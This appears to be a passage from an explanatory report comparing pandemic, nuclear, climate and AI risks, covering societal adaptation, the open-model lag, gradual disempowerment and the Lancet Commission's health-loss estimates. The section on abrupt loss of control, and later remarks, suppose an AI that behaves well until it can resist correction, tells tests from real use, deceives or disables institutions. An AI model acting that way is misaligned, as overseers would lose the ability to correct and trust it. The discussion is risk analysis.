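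Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In the table, suppose the safeguards also prevent 20 units of everyday harm, such as ordinary cyberattacks. Their losses fall to 0 and 500, so adding them is never worse than carrying on, whatever the probability. A reader of the essay replied that such policies should also do enough if the risk is high, and that the essay's confidence that restrictions would backfire conflicts with its doubts about everyone else's forecasts. Choosing between safeguards and stopping still requires at least a rough probability, because stopping is still better if the risk is above 60 per cent.

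## When can societies adapt instead of predicting?

People can sometimes respond after they learn how dangerous something is, though the usual rules for deciding without a trusted probability assume that they must choose beforehand. In May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour. Automated trading probably contributed to this "flash crash". Regulators didn't need to have known the probability of such a crash to respond to it. They introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

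Narayanan and Kapoor cite this episode in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay on how AI will affect society. The episode is an example of adaptation, which means reducing harm by adjusting to a hazard as it unfolds or after it strikes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they advise policymakers to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more mildly that adaptation should complement limits on what AI systems can do, and uses "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt.

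### What adaptation requires

Adaptation works under four conditions. People must recognise a warning in time, and their response must take effect faster than the hazard grows. The institutions that carry out the response must survive. People must also be able to undo the harm done in the meantime, or at least recover from it. The flash crash met all four conditions, because anyone could see the prices, most of the fall reversed the same day, and the exchanges and regulators were still there to change the rules.

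Relying on adaptation still means predicting how fast a hazard will develop and how visible it will be, but this is often easier than predicting its probability. For example, epidemiologists know roughly how fast respiratory viruses spread, even though nobody knows the chance of a new pandemic next year.

If a hazard doubles every d days and the response takes t days to begin, the hazard grows by a factor of 2<sup>t/d</sup> in that time. The table applies this to an outbreak.

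| Doubling time | Growth in 30 days | Growth in 100 days | Growth in 326 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 64-fold | About 1 million-fold | Beyond the world population |
| 10 days | 8-fold | About 1,000-fold | About 6.5 billion-fold |
| 20 days | 3-fold | 32-fold | About 80,000-fold |

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. An outbreak that doubles every 5 days would double 20 times in that period, growing from 100 infections to about 100 million. Real outbreaks slow down before that because people avoid each other and fewer are left to infect, so steady doubling describes only the early spread.

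Making the vaccine in 50 days would cut the growth to about a thousand-fold, and so would keeping people apart enough to stretch the doubling time to 10 days. A society can therefore make up for a slow response by slowing the hazard, provided it starts early. But halfway through the 100 days, the outbreak has reached only a thousandth of its final size and may not look alarming.

### Vaccines and the pandemics they would miss

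The 326 days in the table run from the publication of the new coronavirus's genome in January 2020 to Britain's authorisation of the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine that December. Design took very little of that time, and the US company Moderna gave its vaccine to a first volunteer about nine weeks after that publication. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest, so meeting the 100-day target depends on work done beforehand, such as testing prototype vaccines for each virus family and keeping factories ready.

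Vaccinating people can take much longer than authorising a vaccine. At the end of 2021, a year after the first doses, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received one. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* that a vaccine within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths. That is a strong case for the mission, but it also shows how much harm happens while a society adapts, even to a virus that killed only a small share of those it infected. A much deadlier virus could also keep factory and hospital staff at home, slowing the response when speed was most needed.

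The response to COVID-19 was lucky in one respect, because earlier research on related coronaviruses had already shown how to design a vaccine. HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of work. It is also a good example of a slow pandemic. HIV had been spreading for decades when doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and effective drug combinations arrived only in the mid-1990s. Slow growth gives people time to respond only once they have noticed it. An infection that doubles every year and goes unnoticed for 20 years grows a million-fold before anyone responds.

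### Rising seas and a failing ocean current

Sea-level rise comes closer to the ideal case for adaptation. The IPCC's 2021 report put it at 3.7 millimetres a year between 2006 and 2018, or about 15 centimetres over 40 years at that rate. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Dutch took more than 40 years to complete their new sea defences, and the sea rose slowly enough for them to finish. Engineers can track the sea level and raise a dyke in stages, so they don't need to know the final level when they start.

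Sea-level rise can't be reversed on any useful timescale, because ice sheets will go on melting for centuries after temperatures stop increasing. Places also differ in what they can afford, so a rise that is manageable in Rotterdam may be unmanageable on an atoll. The IPCC's 2022 report on adaptation distinguishes soft limits, where measures exist in principle but people can't currently use them, often for lack of money, from hard limits, where nothing people could do would avoid intolerable risks. The report found that some coral reefs had already reached hard limits, and that small islands could reach one above 1.5 °C of warming because of a shortage of fresh water.

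A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation would be much harder to adapt to, and nobody can reliably predict when it would happen. In the simulation by van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, a broad area of north-western Europe cooled by more than 1 °C a decade, several times as fast as the world is now warming. They thought no realistic adaptation could cope with this. *Shifts in national land use and food production in Great Britain after a climate tipping point* (Ritchie, Smith and colleagues, 2020) estimated that arable farming could shrink from 32 to 7 per cent of Britain's land, mainly because of drought. Farmers could in principle irrigate, but it would probably cost too much. The circulation might also stay off for centuries, even if the warming that stopped it was reversed.

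### Feeding people after a nuclear war

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine takes less, so a society can't adapt during an attack. But it can learn between crises. Because the Cuban missile crisis ended without a war, Washington and Moscow were able to learn from it that their messages travelled dangerously slowly, and they set up a direct communications link in 1963.

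If a nuclear war put enough soot into the upper atmosphere, most of the deaths would come from famine over the following years, though researchers dispute how much soot would get there. The world's grain stocks equal roughly 30 per cent of a year's use, or less than four months' supply. People eat only a little over 40 per cent of the grain used each year, so the stocks could last about eight months if nobody fed grain to animals or turned it into fuel.

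David Denkenberger and others have studied resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight or after another global shock to farming. These foods include seaweed, sugar made from wood, protein from bacteria that live on natural gas, and hardy crops moved to the tropics. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), Jehn, Dingal and colleagues simulated seaweed growth in a nuclear winter. They found that production could reach the equivalent of 45 per cent of humanity's food needs in 9 to 14 months, though much of it would have to go to animal feed and fuel. The main limit was how quickly people could build the farms.

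On these figures, the stocks would last until about the time the seaweed arrived, if countries shared them evenly and some harvests survived. Even sharing is a bold assumption, and Xia and colleagues assumed instead that trade in food would stop. Seaweed farms also need ropes, boats and fuel, which depend on industry that the war might have destroyed. Preparing before a war could still make a large difference, and would cost little compared with the harm. The same foods would also help after a huge volcanic eruption.

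### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for adapting to AI. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because new methods have to be turned into products and then adopted by people and organisations, a process called diffusion. Each stage limits how fast change can happen. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Such failures make hospitals cautious about complex systems.

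Even outside medicine, people have used AI less intensively than headlines suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, yet it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories likewise gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

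Narayanan and Kapoor call this slow path the median outcome but give no probabilities. On policy, they follow Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before any harm, and liability and resilience, which deal mostly with harm after it occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly, because nobody can establish its dangers before people use it. They would instead strengthen resilience through early-warning systems, mandatory reports of serious failures and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help however AI develops.

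They also favour releasing powerful models openly, so that defenders can use them and no company holds too much power. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so the case for this form of adaptation still depends on how likely one thinks such a system is.

The slow-diffusion argument is reasonable for jobs and economic growth. It is much weaker for attacks, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* A criminal can use AI without redesigning a factory or satisfying a regulator.

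### How long is the buffer?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that the first AI system that can help a novice attack a power grid may be very expensive to train, but matching it soon becomes cheap. Keeping that ability from everyone indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls that worked less and less well. She suggests adapting during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. In that time governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their security.

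The lag between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, measures part of this buffer. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled comparisons. The lag was six months under a stricter rule that required the open model's central score to be higher.

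The true lag may be even longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly. These figures don't measure the ability to make a weapon, so they are only a rough guide to the lag in dangerous skills.

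Four months is slightly longer than the 100-day vaccine target but much shorter than the 326 days the first COVID-19 vaccine took. It is also very little time for a hospital to replace old computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that AI spreads slowly counts against their optimism, because if organisations take decades to adopt AI, many will also be slow to adopt defences against it, while an attacker can start using a model the day it appears. They themselves warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that governments have invested too little in resilience.

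They reply that computer security has adapted to similar threats before. Teenagers once took down leading websites, and the industry responded with better software, automatic testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. That worked because most of the damage could be repaired, unlike the damage from an engineered pandemic.

Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by delaying open versions of a dangerous capability and by forecasting the capability earlier. Forecasting could add more time. If open models lagged closed ones by four months and evaluators foresaw a capability 20 months before the first closed model had it, defenders would have two years to prepare. Doubling the lag without forecasting would give them only eight months. Relying on forecasts makes adaptation depend on prediction again, but predicting what a model will soon be able to do is easier than predicting a catastrophe.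 Toner accepts that the buffer may still be too short if several threats arrive together.

### If people lose control abruptly

Toner's argument is about people misusing AI, and she is less hopeful that societies could adapt to machines more capable than humans. Some researchers fear that such a system could behave well, giving no warning, until it was powerful enough to resist correction. It might then act faster than any government could respond, and it would try to disable the institutions that could stop it. If it succeeded, nobody could undo the result.

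Narayanan and Kapoor think this view is mistaken about how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a company won't trust a system with important decisions until it has done well on less important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them because that was quicker, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI systems to detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

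Gradual trust is a good safeguard against systems that fail openly, but a poor one against a system that can tell a test from real use. The case for adapting also depends heavily on the assumption that people stay in control. An AI system that acted without permission would, like the criminal, have no need to wait for organisations to change.

*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, and that a slow start doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. The outbreak that reaches only a thousandth of its final size halfway through is an example of a slow start followed by rapid growth. This doesn't show that AI will speed up in the same way, but a few calm years can't justify relying on adaptation alone. Adaptation helps with loss of control only if the early failures are small enough to survive and learn from.

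### Why gradual does not mean safe

A slow hazard can still fail to meet the other conditions for adaptation. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive risk, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms add up until they pass a critical threshold. These harms might include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes a gradual loss of control that no single AI system causes.

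In a made-up example, a society has 100 units of capacity to cope with shocks. Each shock destroys 10 units, and the society rebuilds 4 a year. If shocks come every three years, it recovers fully each time. If they come every two years, it rebuilds only 8 units between them, so each shock leaves it 2 units weaker than the one before. The sixteenth shock, 30 years after the first, reduces its capacity to 60 units. If the society collapses at that level, the shock that causes the collapse is no larger than the earlier ones.

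Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that involves no shocks. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US national income has gone to workers, who use it to decide as consumers what firms produce. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did most of this work, people would lose that leverage, even if every system did what its owner asked. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

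The warning signs could be weak because people might be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, while the share of income that goes to people starts at 60 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year. After 30 years people earn nearly four times as much, but their share has dropped to 13 per cent. Many would see no reason to object until they had lost most of their economic influence. Harm can also be hard to trace to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a car crash quickly damages the maker's reputation, while researchers still argue about what social media has done to its users.

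By the time people do object, it may be difficult to go back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives an example of lock-in from Britain's railways, where an Act of Parliament settled a dispute over track width in 1846. Once companies have built to one width, changing it means rebuilding the network. With AI, competition also makes it harder to go back. A firm that brought back human managers could lose customers to one that didn't, and a country that held back could fall behind its rivals.

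The remedies can also weaken people's ability to respond. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes. If that state also had automated police that could predict and prevent protests, citizens would have little bargaining power left.

### Does slow harm leave time to correct course?

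Narayanan and Kapoor take accumulating harms very seriously but think they are unlikely to be existential. Jedlička gives a fuller reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as organised resistance. English textile workers, for example, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also suggests that the European Union's stronger welfare systems and labour protections might absorb job losses better, so the whole world is unlikely to follow one path.

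This is a good objection to any scenario in which people merely watch, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. The machine-breakers' direct impact was short-lived, and Jedlička himself expects that AI could provoke serious social conflict, which might itself do great damage. The writers' strike worked because the studios needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would remove that need, so past strikes are a poor guide to how well future ones would work.

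Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. These measures would make the warning clearer, but people would still have to act on it.

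Flood planners deal with a similar problem by deciding in advance which sea level will prompt them to build the next defence. A government could likewise commit to strengthening human oversight or changing its taxes if labour's share of income fell below, say, 50 per cent. That share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, so a single trigger would sometimes give a false alarm. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because the companies that gain from ignoring the trigger would become more influential as the share fell.

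## What do comparisons of the four risks show?

A common scale would help governments divide limited money and attention among dangers that differ in how fast they unfold, how much evidence there is about them and how bad they could get. In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health proposed one. Its 35 members estimated how many years of healthy life could be lost to 17 threats between 2025 and 2100. They used disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. By this measure, COVID-19 caused the loss of about 500 million years.

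### How the Commission chose its threats

The Commission started from hundreds of candidate threats. According to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026), a threat qualified if it would cause the loss of more than a billion healthy years by 2100 in the Commission's reference scenario, or if it could cause human extinction. It also had to be a threat that governments could realistically act on. The Commission thought only two of the threats, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction.

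The Commission's list leaves out some of the largest causes of death, including coronary heart disease and several cancers, because governments already spend a lot on them. RMF24's *Oto największe zagrożenia zdrowotne XXI wieku* reports that asteroids and supervolcanoes were left out mainly because they are so unlikely to cause a disaster this century. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of an interview with the Commission's co-chair, adds that the Commission thought it was too early to include mirror life. Immune systems might fail to recognise these hypothetical organisms, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life.

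Strictly requiring historical data would have excluded AI as well, since no malicious AI event has yet done damage on a global scale. The Commission instead used the judgements of specialists and superforecasters. Those judgements cover only dangers that forecasters have already thought about, so newer dangers can still be left out. When IHME (2022), the health research institute that Murray directs, announced the Commission, it named pandemics, climate change and conflict among the threats to study, but not AI.

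### What the figures measure

The table gives some of the Commission's estimates, as reported in *Dall’obesità alla guerra nucleare*, on Beppe Grillo's blog, an Italian site.

| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, in billions of healthy years | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 | 19.5–26.9 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 | 12.2–22.8 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | 6.5–28.8 |
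| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 | 0–15.6 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | 0–24.5 |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 | 6.3–13.0 |

For each threat, the Commission modelled a good and a bad future and took the difference, so these estimates measure avoidable harm rather than total harm. Murray, quoted in NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act*, said the estimates show "how much health loss could be avoided in each area". Ibrahim Abubakar, another member, described them in UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100* as the scale of change that policy can realistically achieve.

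A larger danger can therefore have a smaller figure for avoidable loss. In a made-up example, one disaster would destroy 100 billion healthy years of life, and the best policies would cut its probability from 10 to 9 per cent. A second disaster would destroy 20 billion, and the best policies would cut its probability from 10 per cent to zero. The expected loss from the first is five times as large, but policy can avoid only 1 billion years of it, compared with 2 billion for the second.

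### Are the figures weighted by probability?

The estimates for AI and nuclear war must be averages over many possible futures. Spread over everyone alive today, 10.4 billion healthy years is about 15 months each, and even the top of the interval is less than two years, whereas most people would lose decades in an extinction. The nuclear estimate includes 133 million deaths, but Xia and colleagues found that a war between the United States and Russia could leave more than 5 billion people without food, so most of the futures being averaged must not include such a war. According to Beppe Grillo's blog, the estimates for these events can be lower than obesity's because the events are unlikely.

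The AI estimate therefore depends on whose probability it uses. The blog reports that the Commission cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, and AI specialists who put it at 3 per cent. These figures match the medians for superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT.

The central estimate fits the specialists' 3 per cent probability of extinction better than it fits a probability of 0.4 per cent. If extinction accounts for all 10.4 billion healthy years in the estimate, a 3 per cent chance implies a loss of about 350 billion healthy years if it happened, or 42 for each person now alive, which is plausible. At a 0.4 per cent chance, each person would have to lose more than 300 years. This is only a rough check, because smaller AI disasters may account for part of the total.

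If the AI estimate is proportional to the probability, replacing 3 per cent with 0.4 per cent cuts it by a factor of 7.5, to 1.4 billion. AI would then fall from just above nuclear conflict to below climate change, which the Commission puts at 1.89 billion.

The XPT's AI experts disagreed widely, which makes the estimate even less certain. A quarter of them gave 12 per cent or more, which would raise the estimate to at least 42 billion and put AI far above obesity. Another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less, which would lower it to under 0.9 billion, below the threshold that other threats had to meet. The Commission mentions "wide divergence" among forecasters, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, but its interval stops at 15.6 billion and so leaves out the view of a substantial minority of specialists.

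The interval for obesity, by contrast, shows how precisely the Commission could project a harm that doctors already measure every year. Putting both intervals in one column makes them look more alike than they are.

### How climate change and pandemics fit on the scale

The climate figure is the difference in harm between warming of about 1.8 °C and about 4.4 °C, the IPCC's central estimates for the end of the century under low and very high emissions. It covers causes such as extreme heat and air pollution. Infobae reports that the Commission could not fully quantify droughts, water shortages, crop losses or displacement.

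The Commission measured AI and climate change in different ways, so its figures don't show that AI is more than five times as dangerous. The climate figure compares a bad future with a good one and apparently doesn't adjust for how likely the bad one is. If the emissions behind 4.4 °C are implausible, as Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie argue about the most extreme scenarios, weighting by probability would make the figure smaller. An unweighted comparison of a world in which AI causes extinction with one in which it doesn't would give AI a figure in the hundreds of billions.

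The missing harms make the climate figure too low. The Commission used forecasters' judgements about AI disasters that have never happened, but the climate figure includes no similar estimate for a famine or war that warming helps to start. Suppose there were a 1 per cent chance of a climate disaster that killed a quarter of humanity, the threshold that Kemp, Xu and colleagues chose for a global catastrophe. At about 70 healthy years lost per death, the rate implied by the nuclear estimate, that chance would add 1.4 billion years and raise the climate total by about three-quarters. There is no good evidence for the 1 per cent figure, though the 3 per cent used for AI also has no historical record to support it.

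CNN reports that the figures for natural pandemics and obesity are about the same as AI's. Obesity's figure is more than twice AI's, so this is only a loose guide to the pandemic figure. A simple calculation shows what could make that figure large. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, an earlier forecasting study, cites an estimate that a pandemic at least as large as COVID-19 has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of starting each year. That implies about two such pandemics in 75 years. If each caused as much loss of health as COVID-19, the total would be between 0.75 and 1.1 billion healthy years, barely enough to qualify for the list.

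If the Commission's pandemic figure is near 10 billion, most of it must come from pandemics far worse than COVID-19. Cirillo and Taleb had only a handful of cases that severe. The World Health Summit's programme for the Commission's launch, *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, refers to natural pandemics "with the potential to exceed the impact of COVID-19".

### Where one risk ends and another begins

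How an analyst defines the categories also affects which risk a harm counts toward. According to Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*, the Commission's pandemic category covers only natural pandemics "not enabled by AI". A pathogen designed with AI's help counts as an AI risk. A biological weapon made without AI, or a virus that escapes a laboratory, doesn't clearly belong in either category. Yet the XPT's specialists thought engineered pandemics were slightly more likely than natural ones.

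If AI makes biological weapons easier to produce, pandemic risk rises, but the Commission's scale includes the increase under AI. A health ministry that looked only at the pandemic row would miss it, even though stockpiles of protective equipment would help against both natural outbreaks and those caused by biological weapons.

Common Dreams quotes a passage that also puts loss of control over AI systems in the malicious-use category, including cases where a system develops the goal of disempowering people. Such cases require no human malice. The Commission also lists autonomous nuclear weapons among the dangers of AI, and the use of nuclear weapons by AI among the routes to nuclear conflict, so the same war could count under either heading or both. RMF24 warns that the overlaps make it wrong to add the 17 figures together.

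A shared unit is more useful for showing where the harm from a single threat would fall. The Commission estimates that people in sub-Saharan Africa, where no country has nuclear weapons, account for about 2.97 billion of the 9.35 billion healthy years at stake in a nuclear conflict. Their share is nearly a third, mostly because famine would spread far beyond the fighting and the region's population is growing. Changing the disputed probability of war would raise or lower the loss in every region, so it would affect this share much less than the total.

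### Ord's table and the 2023 statement

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord compared risks by the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human interests | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
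| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes, including some not shown | 1 in 6 |

Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while the Commission's figure for AI is only 11 per cent higher than its nuclear figure. Both can be right because they measure different things. A nuclear war that killed 2 billion people would be a huge loss of healthy life, but Ord would count it only if humanity never recovered. He also cares about the future generations that extinction would prevent, whereas DALYs cover only people who have lived. Choosing between the scales is partly a moral decision, so better data on war or AI can't settle it.

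Ord said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he overestimated the risk from AI and underestimated the risk from nuclear war by that much, AI would still be 11 times as dangerous on his scale. But others differ from him by much more than that. His estimate for AI is about 26 times the superforecasters' median for extinction, and his wider category of existential catastrophe may not explain the whole gap. Figures like his also start to look more precise as people repeat them. *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats* gives his total as 16.67 per cent instead of "1 in 6".

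In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a better-known comparison that contains no figures. It is a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

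The statement is about priorities. People could sign it whether they thought extinction from AI was ten times as likely as extinction from nuclear war or a tenth as likely, provided they thought both chances were too high. It also doesn't address the quality of the evidence. Extinction from AI, pandemics or nuclear war would be unprecedented. AI looks like the only speculative risk of the three because pandemics and nuclear weapons have killed people, but neither has ever come close to causing extinction.

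The Commission's similar figures for AI and nuclear war only weakly confirm the statement, because the AI figure, much like the statement, depends on forecasts and specialists' opinions. Converting a disputed probability into healthy years makes the risk easier to compare with obesity but adds no evidence that the probability is right.

Other comparisons use the same words for narrower risks. The Global Challenges Foundation's report for 2026 examines five threats, according to Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025). They include asteroids, which the Lancet Commission left out. The report covers AI only in military decision-making, so its AI chapter has little in common with Ord's AI estimate.

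### Conditions for a fair comparison

Which of two risks ranks higher can depend on whether the threshold is catastrophe or extinction. The superforecasters in the XPT thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors far from the fighting, while an AI system with the goal of killing everyone might keep searching for survivors.

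Estimates must also cover the same period to be comparable, and converting them from one period to another requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. In the 2024 survey of nuclear risk, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. If the yearly risk stays the same, that becomes 3.6 per cent by 2100. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 80 times as many people, by 2100. The larger disaster can't be more likely than the smaller one, so the two estimates are inconsistent if the yearly risk is constant. The two groups may have held different views, or they may have expected the danger to grow after 2045.

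Estimates also assume different amounts of future effort to reduce the risks. Ord took into account that people will probably respond as dangers grow, and said his figures would otherwise have been substantially higher. PAX sapiens' *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) reports that the experts in the nuclear survey thought six policies, including a secure network for crisis communications, could together halve the risk from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. The bad path in the Commission's climate estimate, by contrast, assumes that governments do very little about emissions. Climate change therefore looks relatively worse when that estimate is compared with a nuclear estimate that includes decades of deterrence and diplomacy.

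A measure that counts only deaths within a short period can miss slow disasters. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe is the death of 10 per cent of people within five years, which makes it hard for most climate disasters to qualify. If a series of famines killed 20 per cent of today's population at an even rate over 40 years, only 2.5 per cent would die in any five-year period, so the famines would not count as a catastrophe despite killing twice as many people as the threshold requires. The tournament's estimates of extinction by cause also omit climate change, although they cover AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and natural disasters.

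DALYs create the opposite problem, because they count losses the same way however quickly they occur. RMF24 gives the total burden of disease and injury for 2025 to 2100 as up to 246 billion healthy years lost, or about 3.3 billion a year. An extra 2 billion spread over the whole period would add less than 1 per cent to each year's burden, an increase hospitals could probably absorb. Losing the same 2 billion in one year would raise that year's burden by about 60 per cent and could overwhelm hospitals and food supplies, causing further deaths. A sudden threat may therefore need much more preparation than a slow one with the same total on the Commission's scale, because people have less time to adapt.

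### What kind of evidence each risk has

Comparing the evidence on the four risks is less ambitious than comparing their sizes, but it has better support. The table compares the evidence from the earlier sections.

| | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Hundreds of epidemics, including a few enormous ones | Two bombings in 1945, then accidents, false alarms and crises | Recent warming and climates of the distant past | Small incidents and bad behaviour in tests |
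| Theory | Good for how a known disease spreads | Partial for soot and famine, poor for leaders' decisions | Strong for warming, weak for social collapse | No tested theory of how superhuman systems would behave |
| What researchers can test | Short-range forecasts, vaccines and laboratory safety | Warning systems and fire models | Projections of temperature | Abilities and failures of existing systems |
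| Human adversaries | Only for deliberate attacks | Central to the risk | None for the warming itself, but possible in conflicts it worsens | People who misuse AI, and perhaps AI systems themselves |
| Speed | Weeks to years, or decades for a disease like HIV | Minutes for an attack, years for a famine | Mostly decades to centuries | Disputed, from a sudden attack to decades of lost influence |
| Main source of disagreement | How far past epidemics resemble future ones | Whether the last safeguards would hold, and how much soot would rise | How societies would cope with severe warming | Whether people could keep control of very capable systems |

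The row on adversaries helps explain why evidence stays useful longer for some risks than for others. Publishing a forecast doesn't change how much heat carbon dioxide traps, so a measurement from 1990 is still useful. But a hostile state can change its plans after reading a study of its opponent's warning system. Developers release new AI systems within months, and attackers find new uses for them. Analysts of nuclear and AI risk therefore have to keep renewing their evidence, while climate scientists can mostly add to what they have.

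The table also suggests where research would help most in each field. Better records of exposures and infections would narrow the gap between the estimates of laboratory accidents. On climate change, learning how famine and conflict spread across borders may now be more useful than slightly narrowing the range for climate sensitivity. For AI, it would help to know how well a system's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in ordinary use.

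Some gaps in knowledge are easier to close than others. Publishing recent false alarm rates for the US warning systems would require only a political decision. But even with complete openness, researchers could not know how a future president would react to a convincing alarm.

These comparisons don't show which risk is largest. A better model usually narrows an estimate, but can move it up or down depending on what the model contains. Asteroid impacts have the best models of any danger discussed here, and Ord gives them one of the lowest probabilities on his list. Surveys of the sky lowered the estimated death toll, but they would have raised it enormously if they had found a large asteroid heading for Earth.

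The size of a risk can't be inferred from the lack of a model. Nobody had a model of the HIV epidemic while the virus was spreading unnoticed. But many claimed dangers, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an imminent alien landing, have no model because they aren't real. People have to judge claims about unmodeled risks by the mechanism and whatever parts of it they can test.

The table doesn't show how to divide a budget among the four risks either. That depends on what each measure costs and how much harm it would prevent, and a well-understood danger may be the cheapest to reduce. Even a research budget shouldn't automatically go to the risk with the widest disagreement, because answering the questions that researchers can resolve soon may do little to narrow it, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found for AI.
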